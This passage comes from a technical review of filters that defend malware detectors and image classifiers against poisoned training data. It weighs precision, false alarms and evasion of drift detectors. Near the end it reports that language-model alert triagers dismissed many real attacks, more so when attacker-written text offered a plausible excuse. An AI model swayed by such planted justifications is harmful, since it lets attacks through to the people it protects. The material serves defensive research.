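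Human annotators also failed to produce a pure enough set. The researchers hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 92% of the flipped labels but missed more than 86% of the correctly labelled images with altered pixels. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. At those rates, checking a set that is 10% poisoned would leave about 1% poison if the labels were flipped and more than 9% if the pixels were altered.

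Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a clean subset automatically by searching for a split of the data where a network trained on one part does badly on the rest, on the theory that poisoned samples follow different patterns from clean ones. It selected poison-free sets under a wide range of image attacks. Falsely labelled near-copies of a real program could also raise the network's loss, but so could a rare, genuine malware family.

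### Twenty-two verified images

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller verified set that includes poisoned examples. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. These 22 images are too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares every other image with all of them and takes a weighted vote.

The researchers first trained a network on CIFAR-100, a separate image collection, to place images of the same class close together. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image *i* and verified image *j*, and *g*ⱼ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, the score is

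*ĝ*ᵢ = Σⱼ *g*ⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ).

SAGE deletes the image if its score is at least 0.5. The number τ controls how strongly the closest verified images dominate the vote. Han and colleagues learned it during training, and their appendix gives values of about 13 and about 3.5 for the same settings. With τ = 13, the calculation for an invented image looks like this:

| Verified images | Similarity | Weight |
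|---|---|---|
| Poisoned image 1 | 0.80 | 32,860 |
| Poisoned image 2 | 0.70 | 8,955 |
| Clean image of the same class | 0.60 | 2,441 |
| Another clean image of the same class | 0.50 | 665 |
| 18 clean images of other classes | 0.10 each | 66 in total |

The poisoned images have a combined weight of 41,815 out of 44,987, so the score is 0.93 and SAGE deletes the image. With τ = 3.5, the score would be 0.42 and the image would stay.

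A mistake in the verified set could have the same effect. If the first "clean" image of the same class were poisoned and had a similarity of 0.85, the score would fall from 0.93 to 0.40. Han and colleagues didn't test such mistakes.

They tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks without a trigger, each at three strengths, with 500 poisoned images. In every test, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It deleted 769 to 995 images per test, and 35% to 51% of those were clean. Koh and colleagues had left open whether a small verified set could stop an attacker without rejecting too much clean data. On these images it could, since SAGE deleted no more than about 1% of the clean ones.

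Attack success fell to between 0% and 5%, but for one of the three attacks, gradient matching, the comparison with the unfiltered classifier is doubtful. In the test at the lowest strength, Deep k-NN deleted only about 205 of the 50,000 images, 19 of them poisoned, yet accuracy fell from 94.9% without a filter to 89.7%, and attack success fell from 75% to 10%. Deleting so few images should hardly change either number. The training set-up may have differed between the filtered and unfiltered runs. If so, that difference also explains some of SAGE's apparent protection in that test.

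The verified clean images need to cover every class. In one comparison, SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when it used a balanced set, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when it used a randomly drawn one. With the random set, it also needed around five verified poisoned images, instead of two, to find most of the poison. A random draw of 20 clean images from ten equally sized classes misses 1.2 classes on average. For example, if a clean truck image has a similarity of 0.30 to both poisoned images and 0.10 to each of 20 clean images, none of which are trucks, its score is 0.57 and SAGE deletes it. If the set contains two clean trucks with a similarity of 0.60, the score is 0.02.

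A balanced set of trusted examples would be much harder to build for malware. Benign software doesn't divide neatly into ten classes, and even two examples of each malware family in EMBER2024 would be more than 13,000 files.

SAGE was weaker against clean-label backdoors, where the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training set:

| Backdoor attack | Attack success, no filter | With SAGE | Accuracy with SAGE |
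|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% |

Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rate of the three Wicked attacks to 10% or less, but the retrained classifier's accuracy was only 46% to 55%.

### Evading a small verified set

Han and colleagues argue that SAGE would be hard to evade because an attacker doesn't have the network's weights and can't know which images an expert will verify, but they didn't test this. KuafuDet's developers made a similar argument about their secret references, and Dey and Islam's results show how much an attacker gains from knowing the scoring rule. The argument is a little stronger for SAGE because the defender can choose the verified images after the poisoned data has arrived.

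They accept that an attacker could instead make the poisoned samples different from one another, so that verifying one reveals little about the rest. Koh and colleagues' attacker placed the poisoned samples close together. A defender who used both kinds of filter would leave the attacker fewer options, although nobody has tested that combination on malware.

SAGE could suit the near-copy attacks on antivirus labels. One verified near-copy of TikTok with a false "malicious" label should be enough to identify the other 99. But genuine versions of TikTok are almost as similar to that near-copy. If a genuine version has a similarity of 0.99 to two verified near-copies and 0.97 to two verified genuine ones, its score is about 0.56, and SAGE deletes it. The formula does not use the class label of the file it is judging. For this kind of poison, a defender could flag only files that have the same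 false label as the verified near-copies.

### The cost of finding verified poison

Collecting the twenty-two images requires finding two poisoned ones. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, an expert inspecting images at random will need about 200 inspections on average to find two. At an hour per file, 200 inspections would take an analyst five weeks. Finding two of Lan and colleagues' five near-copies of TikTok among about 33,000 apps would take about 11,000 inspections, or more than five years at the same rate.

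A vendor can do better by starting from a known failure. If customers complain that a harmless program is being blocked, an analyst can inspect the training files closest to it. Customers won't complain about missed malware until someone discovers the infection, so the search may start much later.

Zeng and colleagues' annotators had only an image and its label to go on, whereas a malware analyst can run a program and see what it does. That should expose a false label but not a clean-label backdoor, because the poisoned program really is harmless. To catch the backdoor, the analyst would have to notice that the program's feature values are unusual and decide whether they came from an attacker or from a developer's unusual choices.

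## False alarms when the filter runs on a live feed

A company that retrains its detector every week has to filter that week's samples, nearly all of which are clean. Suppose a week's feed holds 100,000 samples, of which 500 (0.5%) are poisoned. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones will flag 450 poisoned samples and 1,990 clean ones. Its precision is 450/2,440, or 18%.

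If *p* is the share of poison in the feed, *r* the filter's recall and *a* its false alarm rate (the share of clean samples it flags), then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *a*(1 − *p*)).

The table keeps *r* at 90% and *a* at 2% and changes only *p*.

| Poison in the feed | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
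| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

Precision reaches 50% only when poison makes up about 2.2% of the feed. Most of the label-flipping experiments used 10% or more, where such a filter looks good. Lan and colleagues' five near-copies of TikTok were 0.015% of their training set, and at that level fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The number of flags is also a poor warning sign, since it rises only from about 2,009 to 2,088 when poison increases from 0.01% to 0.1% of the feed.

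Higher recall would hardly improve precision. In the first example, catching all 500 poisoned samples would raise precision from 18% to 20%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about network monitoring. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a monitor catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alerts are wrong. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% of its alerts are wrong, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop looking at them.

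### A filter in front of the training set

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) tested a filter on a simulated live feed. They split a collection of Windows programs into four parts: 40% to train the detector, 20% to act as the incoming feed, 20% to train the filter and 20% for the final test. The simulated attacker knew which features the detector used but had to practise on a substitute detector trained on public data. The poison was working malware camouflaged with material from harmless programs.

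The table shows the results when the poison entered the training set labelled "benign". A program's import table lists the outside functions it uses, and its sections are the blocks that make up its file.

| Additions to the malware | Poison share | Malware caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 to the import table | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
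| 8 of each | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% |

The lightest change did the most harm with the least poison. The detector's AUC stayed at about 0.992 in every row, so it still ranked files by risk as well as before, but the score at which it called a file malicious rose from 0.60 without poison to 0.79 in the worst case. Resetting that threshold might have recovered some of the lost detection, but with more false positives. Performance stayed stable when the same files entered the training data with correct labels.

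The filter consists of three gradient boosting classifiers, one trained on byte frequencies, one on text strings and libraries, and one on file structure. It admits a file only if all three agree. This is closer to nested training than to a neighbour vote, so the filter is not similarity-based. It removed 95.6% of the poison with eight additions of each kind and kept 84.5% of the clean data.

At the paper's own poison share of 6.73%, the precision is

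(0.956 × 0.0673) / (0.956 × 0.0673 + 0.155 × 0.9327) ≈ 31%.

If the 6.73% refers to the whole retrained set, poison made up a larger share of the feed, and the filter's precision on the feed was higher. At 0.5% poison, the same filter's precision would be 3%.

The filter probably discarded much of the clean data for little gain. The structural classifier alone caught 94.2% of the poison and misclassified 5.7% of the test files. The byte-frequency classifier caught 25.0% of the poison and misclassified 11.6% of the test files, including more than one in six benign files. If the structural classifier had filtered alone, and each of its mistakes on clean files were a false alarm, precision would have been about 54%.

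Dolejš and colleagues write that their filter detects import changes easily, but their tables give no removal rate for the most harmful poison. They also don't report how the detector performed after training on the filtered data. They used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, and left repeated rounds to future work.

### New software looks like poison

A fixed false alarm rate is a simplification, because a filter makes most of its mistakes on files that don't resemble known ones. *FARM* (2026) distinguishes the appearance of new malware families from changes in the behaviour of known families. In the Android data used in *TIF* (2025), the Dowgin family was common in the training period and gradually disappeared, while Artemis emerged. *SEED* (2026) notes that harmless software also changes because developers add features.

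Every malware family is rare in its first week, and its first few files have no relatives in the training set. Their nearest neighbours are unrelated files that may carry a different label, so a similarity-based filter can flag them. A loss-based filter flags them as well, because a classifier trained on older data fits them badly.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a detector on three months of the BODMAS collection of Windows files and ran it on the next eleven months. Over that period, the share of each month's malware that came from families the detector had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18%. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. Monthly retraining kept overall detection between 96% and 99.5%, but only because the new files were added to the training set.

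Unusual harmless software is at least as troublesome. Canale trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on data that excluded all benign programs built with one common set of Microsoft development tools. MalConv then marked 29.9% of benign files built with those tools as suspicious, compared with 0.09% of benign files built with familiar tools. A gradient boosting model that used structural features performed much better on the same files. The network had learned to recognise the tools used to build a program instead of what the program does.

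MalConv is a detector, but a training filter could make the same mistake. Suppose 5,000 of the 99,500 clean samples in the first example are of an unfamiliar kind, and the filter flags 30% of those and 2% of the others. It raises 3,390 false alarms, and its precision falls from 18% to 12%. It also deletes 1,500 of the 5,000 unfamiliar samples that the company was retraining to learn from.

Poison filters conflict with methods for adapting a classifier to changing data. According to *Trident* (2026), the usual method is active learning, in which experts label a selection of new samples and the developer retrains on them. Developers often choose the samples that look least like the old training data, so a company that uses both methods pays analysts to label the same files that its filter tends to discard.

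### Attacking the tools that look for change

A drift detector is a similarity-based filter that picks out the samples least like the training data. Yang and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested whether an attacker can get past two such detectors.

CADE uses a neural network called an autoencoder, which compresses each sample into a short row of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. CADE measures the sample's distance *d* from the centre of each class in the compressed space and compares it with the median distance *m* for that class:

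anomaly score = |*d* − *m*| / (*bm*),

where *b* is a constant. The sample's final score is the lower of its scores for the two classes. If *b* is 1, a file at distance 10 from the benign centre (median 2) scores 4, and if it is at distance 6 from the malicious centre (median 3), it scores 1 there. Its final score is 1, because it is a fairly ordinary piece of malware.

Transcendent counts the training samples of a class that fit the class at least as badly as the new sample does. If 30 of 1,000 benign programs do, the new sample's credibility as benign is 0.03. Transcendent multiplies this by a confidence score, which is 1 minus the sample's credibility as malware, and treats low results as signs of drift.

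In the experiments, analysts inspect the 500 most drifted files from one month's feed of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps, and block any malware among them. The attacker's malware succeeds only if the classifier classifies it as benign and it is not among the 500 inspected files. At an hour per file, the inspection would occupy about three analysts full time.

The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used a clean-label backdoor. With 100 poisoned Windows files, the attack succeeded 87% to 100% of the time against the classifier alone. When a drift detector was added, more poison sometimes lowered the success rate. The autoencoder has to encode the poisoned samples distinctly to rebuild them, and there is little room for them near the benign centre, so it moves samples with the trigger outwards. In one small autoencoder, triggered malware moved from a distance of 1.15 to 2.33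 as the poison increased from 100 files to 1,000.

Larger changes to a malware file make the classifier more likely to label it benign, but they can fail because they also produce feature values that no training sample has, which CADE treats as drift.

This protection depends on the design. With a larger autoencoder on the same Windows data, the distance did not grow with the poison. Versions of Transcendent that used an ordinary classifier's internal features were much easier to evade. The attacker in these tests was also not trying to avoid looking unusual. Yang and colleagues assumed that the company retrains on the most drifted files it has seen, so the poison had to look unusual to get into the training set.

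The experiments don't measure how the filter affects clean data. To isolate the effect of poisoning, the researchers added only poisoned samples to the training set, so the results don't show what share of the 500 files analysts would inspect would be harmless.

### How many errors a vendor can accept

Vendors tolerate very few false positives, because each one may cause the product to delete a customer's program. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) gives 0.1% as the highest acceptable false positive rate for products in use, with 0.001% or less preferred.

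*The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022), by a malware analyst at the antivirus company G DATA, argues for a false-positive limit below 0.001%. The Windows folder on a typical PC contains roughly 500,000 files. A false-positive rate of 5%, about what KuafuDet's published results imply even without an attack, would wrongly flag 25,000 of them as malware, and a rate of 0.001% would flag five. The analyst's early detector caught 98.5% of malware with a false-positive rate of 8.8%, but only 37.8% when that rate was reduced to 0.17%.

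Independent laboratories test for false alarms with large sets of harmless files. Emsisoft, an antivirus vendor, reported no false positives on the 100,000 clean programs in its VB100 certification test of March 2026. A training filter with a 2% false alarm rate would flag 2,000 of those programs.

AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), from another testing laboratory, lists the harmless packages that 20 products wrongly blocked in March 2026, from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. Nine products exceeded the ten false alarms that the laboratory allows before lowering a score. Some vendors dispute results by arguing that the program was too new or that other vendors also detect it. AV-Comparatives rejects such excuses and reports seeing vendors copy each other's verdicts more and more.

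Many of the errors overlap. Fifteen of the 20 products blocked part of one package, Thinkgrinder. Some of those products share an engine, but ten remain if products with identical lists are counted once. A rule that labels a program malicious when five independent engines flag it could therefore mislabel such a program even without an attacker.

A high false alarm rate matters less in training, because customers don't notice when a vendor discards a file from a large collection. CrowdStrike, a security company, says it collects about 86 million new files a day, counted by hash. Losing many copies of common software would do it little harm. The only twenty examples of a new accounting program would be harder to replace, and a detector trained on nothing similar is more likely to block that program.

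*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* contains some evidence of that link. The retrained classifier's false positive rate was 2.0% to 2.1% after the defence deleted the suspect clusters of Windows files. The rate was about 1.6% when the defence kept those files and overwrote their important features, although far more of the attack survived. On G DATA's Windows folder, the difference amounts to roughly 2,000 more false alarms. Even the lower rate is far above what vendors accept.

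### What a wrong flag costs

A company can delete a flagged sample, relabel it, give it less weight in training, or hold it until someone has checked it. The table shows the effect of each response on the feed in the first example, assuming that all 500 poisoned samples carry false labels. In the fourth row, flagged samples have a tenth of the normal weight.

| Response | Wrong labels in training | Share of the training data | Cost to the 1,990 clean samples |
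|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 500 | 0.50% | None |
| Delete | 50 | 0.05% | All lost |
| Relabel | 2,040 | 2.04% | All get a false label |
| Reduce weight | Equivalent to 95 | 0.10% | Nine tenths of their influence lost |
| Hold for review | 50 | 0.05% | All delayed |

Relabelling leaves four times as many wrong labels as doing nothing, because the filter's precision is far below 50%. *ADAPT* (2025) reports good results from pseudo-labelling, a related technique in which a detector labels new samples itself, but the method was designed for natural change in software. If an attacker has already corrupted the detector, its labels can carry the error into the next round of training.

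Wrongly deleting a clean sample does less harm than wrongly relabelling it, but the harm depends on which samples are deleted. Losing 1,990 clean samples from 99,500 is trivial if they are spread evenly. But if they include all 40 files of a new ransomware family, the detector learns nothing about that family that week. This can happen every week, because the family stays unfamiliar for as long as the filter keeps deleting its files.

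Reducing the weight of flagged files limits the damage from both false alarms and poison. At a tenth of the normal weight, a wrongly flagged family of 40 files counts as four, so the detector still learns a little about it. But flagged poison also keeps a tenth of its influence, and poison the filter misses keeps its full weight. Reducing the weight therefore works poorly against attacks that need only a handful of samples, unless the weight is so small that the effect is nearly the same as deletion.

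Holding a sample for review lets analysts reverse a mistake, which suits new software best, but review is slow. One analyst would need 61 weeks to review 2,440 flagged files at an hour each, and another 100,000 files would arrive every week. Canale judged detection systems by what they find within ten false positives a day. At ten a day, a security team would need 199 days to clear one week's 1,990 false alarms. An attacker could also lengthen the queue by submitting thousands of odd but harmless files.

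Some of the checking needs no analyst. A company can hold only the flagged files and apply Joyce and colleagues' rule of scanning a file again after 30 days. This keeps new families out of training for a month, though, and some false verdicts spread between engines during the wait. *LAMDA* (2025) reports that requiring more engine votes on VirusTotal may make malware labels more trustworthy but drastically reduces the size of the dataset.

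A language model could do the first check. Canale tested this on security alerts from a simulated company network. That task differs from inspecting training files but has the same imbalance between false alarms and attacks. The models dismissed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had found. The results were worse when text controlled by the attacker included a plausible excuse, such as a reference to an authorised repair.

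The models did better when a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. With this rule, Google's Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement in three simulations, but missed four in three later simulations. A training filter could use a similar rule, such as having a person review any flagged group that would change the verdict on a widely used program.

### What a fair test reports

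Recall is a poor guide to whether a company could run a filter, so a fair test should also report how many samples the filter removed and what share of them were clean. The test should include a feed with no poison, since that is probably what most companies have in most weeks. A reader can then combine the false alarm rate from that run with the recall to work out the precision for any share of poison.

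The filter's limits have to be fixed in advance on older data. Canale set one detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the rate was 0.35% and 0.62% in two later months. He found the same problem in his simulated network, where limits chosen on three runs gave an average of about ten false positives a day over seven new runs, but more than ten in two to four of those runs. Testing month by month, in the order the files appeared, would show this problem. A sudden rise in the share of flagged samples is also worth reporting, because it can come from an attack, a new development tool or a new family.

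The test should then retrain the classifier on what the filter kept and measure its false positives as well as the attack success rate. This needs many clean files. If the classifier produces no false positives on 1,000 clean files, its true rate could still be 0.3%, which is 300 times G DATA's limit. Even with none on 100,000, the true rate could be 0.003%, three times the limit.

Finally, the results should be broken down by malware family and kind of benign software, with the worst groups listed. In Canale's experiment, if 1% of the benign files had come from the unfamiliar development tools, the average share marked as suspicious would have been about 0.4%, which looks acceptable even though it would have included nearly a third of the programs built with those tools.
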